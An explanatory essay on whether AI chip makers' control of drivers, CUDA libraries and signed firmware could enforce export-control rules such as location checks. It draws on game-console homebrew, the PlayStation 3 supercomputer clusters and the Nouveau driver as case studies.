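# Dependence on Vendor Drivers and Software as a Means of Enforcing Rules on AI Chips

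## What software does an AI chip need before it can train a model?

An AI chip is a processor designed for the arithmetic of neural networks, mainly multiplying large tables of numbers. Most of the chips that train large models are graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia designs most of those, though AMD, Google, Huawei and others have rival AI chips. To do anything useful, each chip needs firmware (software that runs on small control processors inside the chip to start and manage it), a driver that connects it to the host computer, compilers that turn source code into instructions for that chip, and libraries of ready-made routines. The chip's vendor, the company that designs it, usually writes most of this software, and customers turn to the vendor's engineers when something breaks.

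Policymakers care about this dependence because the United States restricts who may buy the most advanced AI chips, and some chips reach forbidden buyers anyway. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed enforcing rules through the chip or the software around it. To escape such a rule, an operator might have to give up whatever the vendor supplies. Software leverage is the power to make an operator follow a rule because the operator needs software or support that only the vendor provides. The amount of leverage a vendor has varies between layers of software.

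### The rules in question

A governed chip is an AI chip whose sale, location or use is subject to rules that a mechanism on or around the chip helps to check or enforce. The proposal closest to becoming law, the Chip Security Act, concerns location, and in November 2026 Congress was considering it for inclusion in its annual defense bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a committee version that would require exported chips to have a security mechanism in software, firmware, hardware or physical form within a year of enactment. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists three ways to comply: inspections, company attestations and "pings". *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains how a ping works. A server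 in a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its answer with its own secret key, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel roughly 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometers, and several servers together narrow the area. In *Tracking AI Chips*, researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University policy center, judged pings backed by physical inspections the most feasible method, though they expect this to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs rather than end smuggling. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that Nvidia, on its own initiative, will require AI cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its service for monitoring the identity, condition and location of data-center chips.

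Usage licenses would go further than location checks, because they could stop the chip. In the design that O'Gara and colleagues describe, a license is a cryptographic key that unlocks a set amount of computation. A meter on the chip counts something like clock cycles, and when the allowance runs out the chip slows down or shuts off until a new license arrives. Each license names one chip and carries a serial number, so an operator cannot copy it to a second chip or use it twice. Intel already sells licenses that unlock extra functions on some of its processors, but research on licensing AI chips is at an early stage. Attestation restricts nothing by itself. It is a signed report from a chip that proves its identity and which firmware it runs, and an inspector could use it to confirm that the firmware containing a meter or a location check is still there. (The "company attestations" in the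 bill are another matter: there the word means a firm's own declaration.)

### One matrix multiplication, from Python to the chip

Suppose a researcher types `a @ b` to multiply a 128 × 4,096 matrix $A$ by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix $B$, the sizes used in a sample program from PyTorch's *Generating State-of-the-Art GEMMs with TorchInductor's CuteDSL backend*. Each entry of the result is a sum of 4,096 products, $C_{ij}=\sum_{k=1}^{4096}A_{ik}B_{kj}$. There are 524,288 entries, so computing them all takes about 2.1 billion multiplications.

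That line goes to PyTorch, the open-source framework in which most researchers write their models. Red Hat's *PyTorch Call Stack Deep Dive* (2026) traces a simpler operation that goes through the same software. PyTorch checks the inputs, converts them from Python into the faster language C++, and passes them to a dispatcher, which picks the code to run based on the type of chip and the number format. During training, the dispatcher also makes PyTorch record the operation, and PyTorch later uses that record to calculate how to adjust the model's weights. The process can take more than 20 intermediate function calls, and only the last few differ between an ordinary processor and an Nvidia chip, so the researcher's own code contains almost nothing specific to Nvidia.

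The Nvidia-specific software begins with the library. For matrix operations on an Nvidia chip, PyTorch defaults to cuBLAS, Nvidia's collection of linear-algebra routines. A companion library, cuDNN, covers other common neural-network operations. A competent programmer can quickly write a matrix multiplication that gives correct results, but making it fast is much harder. The programmer has to divide the matrices into blocks that suit the chip's arithmetic units, move data through several levels of memory at the right moment, and schedule thousands of threads. The best choices change with each generation of chips. Speed matters because matrix multiplications take up the majority of GPU cycles in a typical pass through a language model, according to PyTorch's developers. PyTorch's own compiler can also use other tools to generate alternatives to the cuBLAS routines, time the candidates on the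 chip, and keep the fastest. Some of those tools come from Nvidia, and one, Triton, comes from OpenAI.

A compiler has to turn each routine into machine code, whoever wrote it. Nvidia does this for cuBLAS before shipping it, and programmers who write their own GPU programs (small routines that run on the chip) do it with Nvidia's compiler, NVCC. Nvidia's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* explains that NVCC separates the GPU code from the host computer's code and translates the GPU code into PTX, an intermediate code for an idealized chip. An assembler then translates the PTX into machine code for a real chip. Engineers call this machine code SASS, and the cloud company Modal notes that its version numbers are separate from those of PTX.

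Machine code compiled for one generation of chips may not run on another. According to Nvidia's *The CUDA platform*, code compiled for hardware version 8.6 also runs on version 8.9 but will not load on version 9.0. PTX avoids this problem because the driver contains a compiler that can translate PTX into machine code when a program starts. A program from 2018 can therefore run on a chip from 2025 if its developers included the PTX. But translating it for the new chip requires a new driver, which could be a problem for an operator on bad terms with Nvidia.

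Together the language, the compiler, the libraries and the user-mode driver make up CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its chips. The user-mode driver runs inside the researcher's program. It reserves memory on the chip, copies the two matrices into it, loads the machine code and launches it. Adventures with TinyGrad's *Running kernels without CUDA libraries*, a programmer's notebook, shows where this layer meets the one below. The program opens special files that the operating system provides for the chip and sends numbered requests through them to register as a client, list the chips and map memory. Despite its title, the notebook goes back to CUDA's driver library to launch its small test routine. It says more than once that its writer doesn't know what the numbers in the request names mean, which suggests how much an outsider has to work out at this boundary.

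The requests arrive at the kernel driver, the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system and gives programs access to the chip. Starting with driver release R515, Nvidia has published the source code of its Linux kernel driver under licenses that let anyone change and redistribute it. It kept the user-mode driver and the rest of CUDA closed. Every component of the driver has to come from the same release, so an operator cannot run this month's public source with last year's CUDA driver.

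The published driver also depends on firmware. It works only on chips with a GPU System Processor, or GSP, which Nvidia introduced with its Turing generation in 2018. The GSP is a control processor inside the chip that does much of the driver's former work, and the chip accepts only GSP firmware cryptographically signed by Nvidia. The public code therefore sits between closed software above it and closed firmware below it. Once the firmware has set up the chip, the 2.1 billion multiplications take a tiny fraction of a second.

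### From one chip to thousands

Training a large model takes many thousands of chips, each working on its own share of the data or the model. After every step the chips combine their results, typically by adding up the corrections each calculated for the model's weights. Nvidia's communication library, NCCL, does this. It chooses routes through the cluster and moves the numbers, and PyTorch calls it much as it calls cuBLAS. Nvidia publishes NCCL's source code.

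The links between GPUs also need software. In many servers, switch chips connect the GPUs at very high speed, and a program called Fabric Manager manages the switches. According to Nvidia's guide, it configures routes, helps the driver initialize the GPUs and monitors the links for errors. On systems with older switches, it works with Nvidia's kernel driver for the switch. DigitalOcean's *How do I fix a "system not initialized" error on multi-GPU Droplets?* warns customers who rent eight H100 chips in one server that multi-GPU jobs will not start if Fabric Manager is not running, and tells them to check that Fabric Manager's version number matches the driver's.

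Operators of large clusters also need monitoring software, since at that scale some chip or cable is always failing. Nvidia's DCGM tracks the health of the GPUs, and its UFM manages the network between servers. Operators can use both to learn a good deal about where chips are located and how they connect, which a regulator might also want to know.

The table lists the software layers for an Nvidia cluster. Its last column is partly inferred. For example, Nvidia's driver installation instructions start with a file on the operator's own disk and include no activation step, so a saved copy should keep working as long as the chip, the operating system and the neighboring layers don't change.

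| Layer | Who writes it | Is the source public? | Does a saved copy keep working? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework (PyTorch) | An open-source project with many corporate contributors | Yes | Yes |
| Math libraries (cuBLAS, cuDNN) | Nvidia | No | Yes, on the chips they support |
| Compiler (NVCC and its assembler) | Nvidia | No, though Nvidia documents PTX | Yes, but it cannot produce machine code for later generations |
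| User-mode driver | Nvidia | No | Yes, with a kernel driver of the same release |
| Kernel driver | Nvidia | Yes, for chips from 2018 on | Yes, though a new version of Linux may require changes |
| Firmware | Nvidia | No | Yes, with the matching driver and while the chip still accepts that version |
| Communication library (NCCL) | Nvidia | Yes | Yes |
| Link control (Fabric Manager) | Nvidia | No | Yes, with the matching driver |
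| Monitoring on site (DCGM) | Nvidia | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring as a service (Fleet Intelligence) | Nvidia | Not relevant: Nvidia runs the service | Only while Nvidia keeps the service running |

Nvidia writes nearly everything below PyTorch, then, but nearly all of it also keeps working without Nvidia's continued consent.

### Forms of leverage and ways out

A vendor can use an operator's dependence in three ways, and they differ a lot in how soon the operator feels them.

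In the most drastic form of dependence, a chip will not run without something from the vendor. A usage license would work this way, and an operator would notice the same day it lapsed. An Nvidia chip also needs signed firmware to start, but the signature on firmware that the operator saved last year is still valid. The signature lets Nvidia decide which firmware can run, but does not by itself let Nvidia switch off a cluster that already has a copy. Nvidia could do that only if the chip also needed something that expires.

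Withholding new versions takes longer to have an effect, because the cluster at first runs exactly as before. Problems arise later, when the operator buys newer chips that the old driver does not support, learns of a security hole and has no fix, or wants to run a new kind of model that the old libraries handle slowly. Obtaining a single new driver component does not help much, because the components have to match. PyTorch's tests of a new Nvidia tool for writing matrix multiplications give a rough idea of the lost speed. On a B200, a recent Nvidia chip, the tool made some individual multiplications up to 1.78 times as fast, but many of the large ones gained nothing, and the best improvement in running a whole language model was 6.5 percent. Those tests cover one tool and measured running models, not training them. Several years of missed updates would presumably sacrifice considerably more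 speed, but on chips the operator already owns, the loss looks gradual.

The vendor can also refuse to replace failed parts, and its engineers can stop answering questions about why a training run on 10,000 chips keeps stalling. Chips and network equipment fail often enough in large clusters that O'Gara and colleagues think any rule on clusters must allow for replacements. Losing this support will hurt operators with capable engineers and a store of spare chips the least.

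One way for an operator to escape a rule is to run other software on the same chip, such as an open stack, meaning drivers, compilers and libraries whose source code anyone may read, change and run. Whether this removes the rule depends on which layer enforces it. If a location check is part of a monitoring program, the operator can stop running the program. O'Gara and colleagues doubt, for much the same reason, that cluster-management software could securely enforce limits. If the check is in signed firmware, it stays in place even when the operator replaces every layer above it.

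The operator's other way to avoid the rule is to switch to another vendor's chips. The PyTorch code would mostly carry over, because PyTorch's dispatcher is designed to send the same operation to different hardware. GPU programs written in CUDA would not, nor would the tuning that went into them, so the operator would need the new vendor's equivalents for everything from the math library down. The operator would also have to find and buy the new chips in quantity, which would cost much more than the software if the old cluster cost billions of dollars. The rule would still apply to the old chips, but not to work moved to the new ones.

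## Why could game consoles run without their makers' software?

Game console owners have done without the maker's software for decades. Makers design consoles to run only approved programs, but people also write and run programs without the maker's permission, which are called homebrew. Once a console could run unapproved code, its owners needed little other software, and a few volunteers could write it in their spare time. If the software for AI chips were as easy to replace, dependence on the vendor would be a weak means of enforcing rules, but a training cluster needs far more software than a console. Scientists who built clusters out of consoles ran into problems that the hobbyists never had.

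### What the volunteers had to write

The compiler was the easiest part because volunteers only had to adapt GCC, a free compiler. GCC could already produce code for PowerPC processors, which Nintendo used in the GameCube and Wii, and for MIPS processors like the one in the Nintendo 64. According to *List of development tools*, a page on the hobbyscene's wiki WiiBrew, the most important tool for the Wii is devkitPPC, a version of GCC that comes with standard C libraries based on Newlib, another free project. The group behind devkitPPC, devkitPro, also distributes example programs and ready-made copies of common free libraries for fonts and images.

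GCC has no routines for drawing on a Wii's screen or reading its discs, so programmers use libogc, a collection of low-level libraries that a developer called shagkur first wrote for the GameCube. WiiBrew's *libogc* page lists support for graphics, video, sound, the disc drive, memory cards and threads. The collection replaces the development kit that Nintendo supplies to licensed studios, and does roughly the job that drivers do for an AI chip. However, homebrew programs generally still used Nintendo's firmware, which ran on the Wii's second, smaller processor, to reach the network and the USB ports.

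Other developers dispute how much of libogc the volunteers worked out for themselves. In 2025 Hector Martin, lead developer of the program most Wii owners use to start homebrew, closed that project to further contributions. According to a notice on its code page, fail0verflow's *hbc*, large portions of libogc were taken directly from Nintendo's kit, decompiled and cleaned up. Martin had believed since at least 2008 that the library contained ill-gotten code, according to Hackaday's *libogc allegations rock wii homebrew community* (2025). The maintainers of RTEMS, a free operating system, then compared libogc with old versions of their own work. RTEMS Project's *RTEMS DevKitPro/LibOGC Copying Of Code Without Attribution* (2025) reports sufficient evidence of copying. If the accusations about Nintendo's kit are right, libogc is poor evidence that outsiders can rebuild a vendor's library from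 scratch, because its developers had the vendor's version to work from.

The Nintendo 64 has a similar open-source kit, Libdragon. It combines GCC with its own libraries for graphics, sound, files and debugging, and it includes open-source boot code that starts programs up to five times as fast. It replaces Nintendo's official library, libultra, and improves on it in places. For example, Libdragon's compiler can use the processor's full 64-bit registers, while libultra and commercial games follow 32-bit conventions. Libdragon leaves in place a chip that checks whether a cartridge is authentic, handles part of the startup and manages the controllers, as the volunteer-run wiki N64brew explains.

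Someone also had to find out how the hardware behaved. n64.dev's index, *Awesome N64 Development*, links to notes on cartridge wiring, the boot process and the coprocessor that handles graphics and sound. Much of this material comes from people who write emulators, programs that imitate the console on a PC, and some of it is as informal as a comment on an emulator's issue tracker.

### Why so little was enough

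Every Nintendo 64 has essentially the same processors, and Nintendo never released a faster version that needed new drivers. Once a volunteer worked out how the graphics hardware behaved, that knowledge applied to every console sold. Libdragon's developers say that a programmer can write 99 percent of a game using only an emulator called Ares and be confident that it will run on the real machine. It would be hard to have that confidence if the hardware changed every year or two.

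Each console also worked alone, so nobody had to write software to combine the results of a thousand Wiis or to keep the other 999 working when one failed.

Speed mattered only up to a point on a console, because a game has to draw each frame before the screen needs it and gains little from drawing it sooner. Libdragon's developers did care about efficiency, and their sound library can play a ten-channel piece of music with less than 3 percent of the main processor's time. But if a homebrew game ran slowly, its programmer could simplify the graphics. The operator of a training cluster who loses 20 percent of its speed to bad software has to pay for a quarter more chip time to do the same work.

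The hobbyists were also in no hurry. Nintendo launched the Nintendo 64 in 1996, mainly as a machine for 3D games, yet Libdragon still offers 3D graphics only in its preview version, which its developers warn may change at any time. A delay of thirty years was acceptable because this was a hobby and the volunteers had no new official software to keep up with.

### What console makers could still withhold

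Makers of newer, connected consoles could, however, withhold online play and new games from owners. On March 28, 2010, PlayStation Blog's *PS3 Firmware (v3.21) Update* announced that Sony would release an update on April 1 removing OtherOS, which let PlayStation 3 owners install another operating system, usually Linux. Owners could refuse the update, but they would then lose access to the PlayStation Network, including online games and chat. They would also be unable to play games or Blu-ray discs that required the new version, play copy-protected video from a media server, or get later features.

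These losses were serious for someone who bought the console to play games, and they would grow with each new release. Someone who used the console only to run Linux needed nothing on the list. The update therefore pressured owners roughly in proportion to how much they wanted Sony's future products, and the US Air Force was among those who wanted them least.

### PlayStation 3 supercomputers

Scientists had tried to compute with consoles before. In 2002 Sony released a Linux kit for the PlayStation 2, and a team at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois connected 60 to 70 of the consoles. The Verge's *The rise and fall of the PlayStation supercomputers* (2019) describes two memory bugs that the team could not fix. The bugs left the machines unstable after every run, so someone had to restart them, and the team soon moved on. Although Sony had approved this use of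 the console, faults below the researchers' own code spoiled it.

The PlayStation 3, which came out in late 2006, suited them much better. Its Cell processor, designed jointly by Sony, IBM and Toshiba, has one general-purpose core and eight simpler cores for fast arithmetic. Linux programs could use six of the simpler cores. IBM sold servers with the same kind of chip, but the console was far cheaper. The LA Times' *Is the Air Force's Playstation 3 supercomputer program on its last life?* (2010) explained that Sony subsidized the console, hoping to earn the money back on games. The Air Force's funding request, quoted in HotHardware's *Blunderingly, Sony Nukes PS3 Supercomputing*, put a server with two Cell processors at up to $8,000 and two PlayStation 3s at about $600.

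Gaurav Khanna, a physicist at the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth who simulates black holes, started with eight consoles that Sony donated. He told Moss (*The PlayStation Supercomputer*, 2018) that one $400 console matched 16 to 32 processor cores in a server costing several thousand dollars. But he spent several months preparing his code and months more cleaning it up. David Bader, who ran a center that trained people to use Cell, thinks the shortage of skilled programmers and tools held back sales of Cell servers.

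The Air Force Research Laboratory in Rome, New York, began with 336 consoles. *Air Force may suffer collateral damage from PS3 firmware update* (Webster, 2010) reports that the lab then wanted 2,200 more, cut that to 1,700, and awarded a $663,000 contract on January 6, 2010. That comes to about $390 per console.

By then, consoles with OtherOS were already scarce, because Sony had replaced the original model in September 2009 with a slimmer one that lacked the feature. The Air Force had to ask the company for the older consoles that Sony was withdrawing from sale, and The Verge reports that getting them took many meetings. The largest PlayStation cluster in the world could be built only because Sony agreed to sell its leftover stock.

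Sony's April update came while the Air Force was still assembling the cluster, but it did not stop the project. The consoles did not need the PlayStation Network, so the laboratory left the old firmware on them. But in a statement reprinted in Techdirt's *Air Force PS3 Supercomputer Screwed By Sony Killing Off Linux Support* (2010), the laboratory said that broken consoles would be difficult to replace, and that those sent to Sony for refurbishment came back with firmware that blocked OtherOS. Engadget's *Air Force feels afterburned as Sony clips the PS3's Linux wings* (2010) predicted that the cluster was "bound to fragment". University clusters faced the same problem and were in a weaker position to negotiate with Sony.

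The Air Force opened the cluster, named Condor, on December 1, 2010, eight months after the update. The press release, *AFRL to hold ribbon cutting for Condor supercomputer* (Littell, 2010), gave the number of PlayStation 3 processors as 1,760. *Integration, Development and Performance of the 500 TFLOPS Heterogeneous Cluster (Condor)* (Barnell, Wu and Linderman, 2013), a paper by the engineers who built it, reports 1,716 consoles, with 22 attached to each of 78 conventional servers. Condor cost $2 million and was one of the 40 fastest computers in the world. A $380 console took about one and a half times as long as a $3,000 server node to run a program that turned radar signals into images, but it cost a fifth as much for each unit of computing speed.

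Two years after the update, Condor had more than 100 users. Its consoles ran Yellow Dog Linux or Fedora 9, a 2008 version of Linux, and the laboratory had also opened the machine to university researchers. Accounts differ on when it ended. Moss reports that in late 2012 the Air Force decided to reuse the floor space and offered Khanna all the consoles, while The Verge says the program ended around 2015. Neither attributes the end to the firmware update, though SlashGear's *How The US Military Used Sony's PS3* mentions that older consoles were in short supply, which made it harder to take the project further.

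When Condor closed, Khanna took 400 of its consoles, which were compatible machines that Sony no longer offered. Renovating a laboratory with enough power and cooling would have cost more than $500,000, so he put them in a $30,000 refrigerated shipping container instead. The cluster was still running in 2019, nine years after Sony withdrew the feature it depended on, though it had shrunk by then.

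By then the consoles were obsolete anyway. Khanna was building his next system from small Nvidia devices that he estimated were about 50 times as energy-efficient. The PlayStation 4 did not appeal to researchers, partly because they could not easily build it into a cluster and partly because, as Khanna put it, "it's just a regular old PC". Sony's decisions stopped these clusters from growing and made repairs difficult, but did not disable working machines that their owners left alone.

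### From consoles to AI chips

An operator of governed chips could, like the Air Force, save working software, refuse updates and keep the machines off the vendor's network. Sony's old firmware, unlike a usage license, never expired, so Sony could restrict only owners who wanted something new from it.

Operators of AI chips would also have trouble with replacements, because a vendor that signs the firmware can decide which version a repaired chip has when it comes back. An operator could buy spares in advance or collect them from clusters that are closing down, as Khanna did. The Air Force could have bought 100 extra consoles for $39,000, at $390 each. But a single advanced AI chip can cost about as much as all 100 consoles, and an operator who has to smuggle chips may not be able to choose how many to set aside.

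Frozen software is likely to become a problem sooner for an AI developer than for the scientists who used consoles. Khanna's black-hole equations did not change from year to year, and his group had written its own fast code for them. AI developers keep changing the models they train, and they compete with companies that buy new chips and get new libraries for them. Console scientists who wanted more speed could also switch from Sony's hardware to something better, as Khanna eventually did. An operator under export controls may have no comparable alternative, which makes the old cluster more valuable and its lack of updates more damaging.

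Condor differs even more from a GPU training cluster in how its machines worked together. Its jobs split neatly into pieces. In the radar program, each console worked on its own part of the image. Barnell and colleagues calculated that a full image five kilometers across would need 1,664 consoles, each receiving 32 megabytes of data every 20.79 seconds. That is about 1.5 megabytes per second for each console, which ordinary network equipment could easily handle. The links that GPUs use to share results during training carry hundreds of gigabytes per second within one of Nvidia's servers. An operator who lost the software for those links would lose much of the cluster's value, even if every chip still worked.

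The PlayStation clusters also provide little evidence about whether outsiders could rebuild that software, because the scientists did not have to rebuild anything. Sony had given them a supported way to install Linux, and IBM had published guides to programming the Cell processor. But Sony's software still ran underneath Linux and prevented it from fully using the console's graphics chip. The volunteers who did rebuild a vendor's libraries, for the Wii and the Nintendo 64, were working on small machines that never changed and did not have to work together.

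Sony also risked little revenue by upsetting a laboratory that bought 1,700 consoles and no games. Nvidia, by contrast, earns its money from chips, and the operators of large clusters are its best customers. Removing a feature after the sale can also be expensive. OSNews' *Sony Does 180 Removes Other OS* (2010) reports that Sony had promised to keep OtherOS only weeks before announcing its removal. Owners sued, and six years later Sony agreed to pay millions of dollars to settle, according to the headline of LWN's *Sony agrees to pay millions to gamers to settle PS3 Linux debacle* (2016). When Nvidia set out to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards in 2021, it applied the limit only to new models, not to cards it had already sold.

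## Which parts can only the chip's maker supply?

Volunteers have been writing a Linux driver for Nvidia's chips since 2007, for most of that time with little help from Nvidia. They cannot write the firmware, because the chips of the last decade accept only firmware that Nvidia has signed. New firmware is therefore the clearest example of a part that only the vendor can supply. But an operator who already has a signed copy can keep using it, much as the Air Force kept using Sony's old firmware, which limits the leverage the signature gives Nvidia.

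### How the chip checks a signature

Nvidia signs firmware with a private key, a number it keeps secret. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can use the public key to make a new signature. Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100, and their successors, the Blackwell chips, use the RSA signature scheme with 3,072-bit keys.

Nvidia reduces the firmware file to a hash, a 384-bit fingerprint that changes completely if even one bit of the file changes. Leaving aside some padding, Nvidia then uses its private key $d$ to turn the hash $h$ into a signature $s = h^d \bmod n$. The chip hashes the file it receives and checks that $s^e \bmod n = h$, where $n$ and $e$ make up the public key. The number $n$ has about 925 digits and is the product of two large primes. A forger would need $d$, and the obvious way to get it is to find those two primes, which nobody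 has publicly shown how to do for a number of that size.

The start-up procedure is public. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes it for people who work on an open-source driver:

1. When the chip receives power, a small security processor inside it, the FSP, starts from read-only memory that nobody can change after manufacture. It does not depend on the host computer, and it has finished its own start-up by the time the driver loads.
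2. The driver sends the FSP a single message. This contains the location in the computer's memory of a small first-stage firmware program, along with the program's hash, a public key, the signature, and settings for the GSP control processor.
3. The FSP checks the signature. If it is valid, the FSP starts the first-stage program, which checks the much larger GSP firmware and starts that.
4. The FSP reports success or an error to the driver.

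The driver supplies the public key, but anyone can rewrite the driver, so something fixed in the chip has to determine which public key is acceptable. Otherwise, an outsider could generate a new pair of keys, sign altered firmware with the private key and send the chip the public one. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a white paper from Nvidia, mention a key fused onto the GPU, which the chip uses in verifying its identity and its firmware. (Many chip designers save space by fusing in only a hash of the public key, and the chip checks the key the driver sends against that hash.) Once the firmware is running, the hardware prevents anyone from modifying it until the next reset, when the checks start again.

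Some H100 cards run another check before any of this. Nvidia's product brief for the H100 NVL (2024), a version that plugs into an ordinary server slot, describes a security device called the CEC, which must authenticate the contents of the GPU's firmware memory before the GPU may boot from it. A reply on Nvidia's developer forum puts the CEC first in the sequence, "if present", followed by the FSP and the GSP.

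On the previous generation, Ampere, the driver had to extract code from the card's own memory and manage two processors through several stages. Hopper replaced this with a single message, which makes it easier for outside programmers to write a driver that starts Nvidia's firmware. Nvidia has not loosened its control over who can write the firmware itself. An outsider can read exactly where the signature goes and what the chip does with it, but cannot produce a valid signature without $d$.

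### Old versions and stolen keys

A signature does not expire, so a chip that checked only signatures would accept every release Nvidia had ever signed, including any with security holes. Rollback protection prevents this. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes it as a ratchet in which the chip stores the lowest version number it will accept, and that number can only go up. The number can be stored in tiny fuses that the chip can blow but not repair. If the stored number is $c$, the chip accepts firmware of version $v$ only if the signature is valid and $v \geq c$.

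Suppose Nvidia finds a flaw in version 7 and releases version 8. A chip with its counter at 7 will run either version. If the update also raises the counter to 8, the chip can never run version 7 again, even though the old signature is still mathematically valid. But if the chip's owner ignores the update, the counter stays at 7. Petrie points out that a single flawed release could therefore remain exploitable indefinitely on such chips. An inspector would want the chip's attestation to include the counter's value, and Petrie was not certain that it does.

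Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* contains an example of such a limit. If customers use Nvidia's Secure AI features with version 1.8.0 or later of the firmware for Hopper servers, Nvidia does not support going back to version 1.7.1 or earlier. The document does not make clear whether the chip would reject the older version or Nvidia would merely decline to help.

Key revocation protects against the theft of Nvidia's private key. A thief could sign altered firmware and give it any version number, so the counter would not block it. The chip would have to stop accepting the key. That would also invalidate every genuine release signed with that key, so Nvidia would first have to distribute replacements signed with another one. The H100 brief lists key revocation among the CEC's functions but does not explain how it works. According to Nvidia's *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPUs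 for Secure and Trustworthy AI*, the company introduced firmware authentication in its data-center chips with the V100 in 2017 and added firmware revocation in the next two generations.

Raising a counter and revoking a key both change something on the chip. If an operator keeps a cluster off Nvidia's network and installs no updates, its chips' counters and accepted keys presumably stay the same.

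These protections also assume that attackers work mainly through software. Nertney and Mandakolathur say Nvidia's confidential-computing mode should withstand threats including software rollback and "basic physical attacks", but they exclude sophisticated physical attacks. Petrie thinks such attacks might need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips, as someone with a smuggled training cluster would have to do. A vendor employee could also insert a backdoor into firmware before the company signs it.

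### Writing firmware and running a copy

Every working cluster already contains the firmware it needs. The GSP firmware comes with Nvidia's driver and is stored on the operator's disk. Each time the machine starts, the driver passes the first-stage program and its signature to the chip, without Nvidia's involvement. Nvidia has to act only when someone needs firmware that does not yet exist.

Based on the checks described above, the table shows the consequences for an operator who has saved a working set of software and can get nothing more from Nvidia.

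| What the operator wants to do | Can the operator do it with saved firmware? |
|---|---|
| Restart the cluster or reinstall its software | Yes |
| Use the firmware on a second-hand chip of the same model | Yes, unless that chip's counter is already higher |
| Write a different kernel driver | Yes, if it sends commands in the form this firmware expects |
| Go back to an earlier release | Only if the counter still allows it |
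| Fix a fault in the firmware | No |
| Remove a location check from the firmware | No |
| Start a newer generation of chips | No, unless the saved release already supports them |

The timing of a rule therefore matters as much as the strength of the signature. If Nvidia puts a location check in the firmware at the factory and sets the counter so that no earlier version will run, the buyer cannot remove the check by rewriting the firmware. If Nvidia adds the check a year after the sale, the buyer can decline the update. Petrie's suggestions for chips already sold are outside the chip: governments could compel owners to update, or companies could lose their warranty or their favorable treatment in future export licensing if they did not. (Firmware that needs a fresh license to keep working would change this.)

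Nvidia is also the only company that can vouch for a chip's identity. Each H100 has its own private key burned into its fuses, and Nvidia keeps the matching public key and issues a certificate for it. In confidential-computing mode, which protects a customer's data from the company that runs the server, the customer is supposed to check that certificate, and Nvidia runs an online service that shows whether the certificate has been revoked. A cloud provider that lost this service would have trouble selling confidential computing, but an operator who trains its own models on its own machines can leave the mode off. Nvidia also offers a way to check chips offline, though it warns that the local revocation data may be out of date.

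### What signed firmware did to Nouveau

The volunteer driver, Nouveau, is close to a natural experiment, because Nvidia twice changed what outsiders could do with its chips while the project was under way. Nouveau's developers had reverse engineered the hardware without documentation from Nvidia. Among other things, they needed to control clock speed. A graphics chip starts at a low speed and the driver then raises it, which engineers call reclocking. A driver that cannot do this leaves much of the chip's performance unused, however good the rest of its code is.

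In his slides *nouveau*, Dave Airlie, who works at Red Hat and maintains the graphics part of Linux, dates signed firmware to the second version of Nvidia's Maxwell generation, in 2014. Nvidia supplied signed firmware for Nouveau, but it was different from the firmware Nvidia itself used and included none for the processor that raises the clock speed. Nouveau could start the new cards and display a picture, but it could not run them fast. According to Phoronix's *Nouveau NVIDIA GSP Firmware Support Merged For Linux 6.7*, the driver had not had good control of clock speeds since the GTX 700 series, which came out before signed firmware.

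The signature requirement also slowed work on parts of the driver that needed no signature. Airlie's slides list the lack of reclocking among the reasons the project stagnated, because work on a driver that would be slow anyway was hard to justify. Nouveau's implementation of OpenGL, a standard way for programs to draw graphics, had received little optimization for that reason. Other companies hired developers away, until only one person was working on Nouveau full time. Much of the remaining effort went into secure start-up, and when the special firmware misbehaved, only Nvidia could really debug it.

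Neither Airlie's slides nor the later reports on Nouveau benchmark it against Nvidia's driver, so they do not show how much speed users lost. *A Nouveau graphics driver update* (Corbet, 2023) reports that a new compiler for Nouveau's graphics programs raised the speed from 20 frames per second to more than 1,000, which suggests that low clock speeds were not the only problem. The compiler sits well above the firmware in the software stack, and volunteers could have written it years earlier. Perhaps they would have if the chips had been running at full speed.

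The second change came when Nvidia let outsiders use its GSP firmware. Corbet reports that Linux may now use the firmware and distributors may ship it, and that Nouveau can now raise clock speeds just as the official driver does. Support arrived in Linux 6.7, which had just entered testing when Corbet wrote. Phoronix still warned readers not to expect Nouveau to match the official driver right away. Owners of cards from 2014 to 2017 gained nothing, because those chips have no GSP.

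So for about nine years, capable programmers could not get around the lack of one piece of signed firmware, and they made progress when Nvidia gave them a file. This is good evidence that outsiders cannot write their own firmware, but much weaker evidence that withholding it would stop an AI developer. Throughout those years, anyone who installed Nvidia's official driver could run the same cards at full speed, so suitable signed firmware was already on millions of computers. Nouveau's developers wanted an independent driver that Linux distributors could legally ship, but an operator that has evaded export controls to get its chips is unlikely to worry about whether it may redistribute the firmware.

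### Moving the driver into the chip

The GSP firmware that rescued Nouveau also let Nvidia publish a driver of its own. After 2018 Nvidia gradually moved work from the part of the driver that ran on the host computer to the GSP, and in May 2022 it published what remained of that part. According to Airlie's slides, Nvidia moved the "secrets" to the GSP, so the rest of the kernel driver no longer had to be secret.

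File sizes give a rough idea of the division. threedots.ovh, a developer's blog, compared the compiled files in 2022:

| Component | Size | Could outsiders read the source? |
|---|---|---|
| Core of the old, closed kernel driver | 44 MB | No |
| Core of the new, open kernel driver | 6.3 MB | Yes |
| GSP firmware | 39 MB | No |

The GSP firmware contains more closed program code than there is open code of every kind in the published core, but the figures do not quite show that Nvidia opened one seventh of the driver and moved the rest into the chip. The closed driver also works on older chips without a GSP, and its 44 MB includes the firmware for those chips' smaller control processors. Most of the 39 MB in the GSP file is data. Judging by the file's table of contents, the main program's executable code takes up only about 9 MB.

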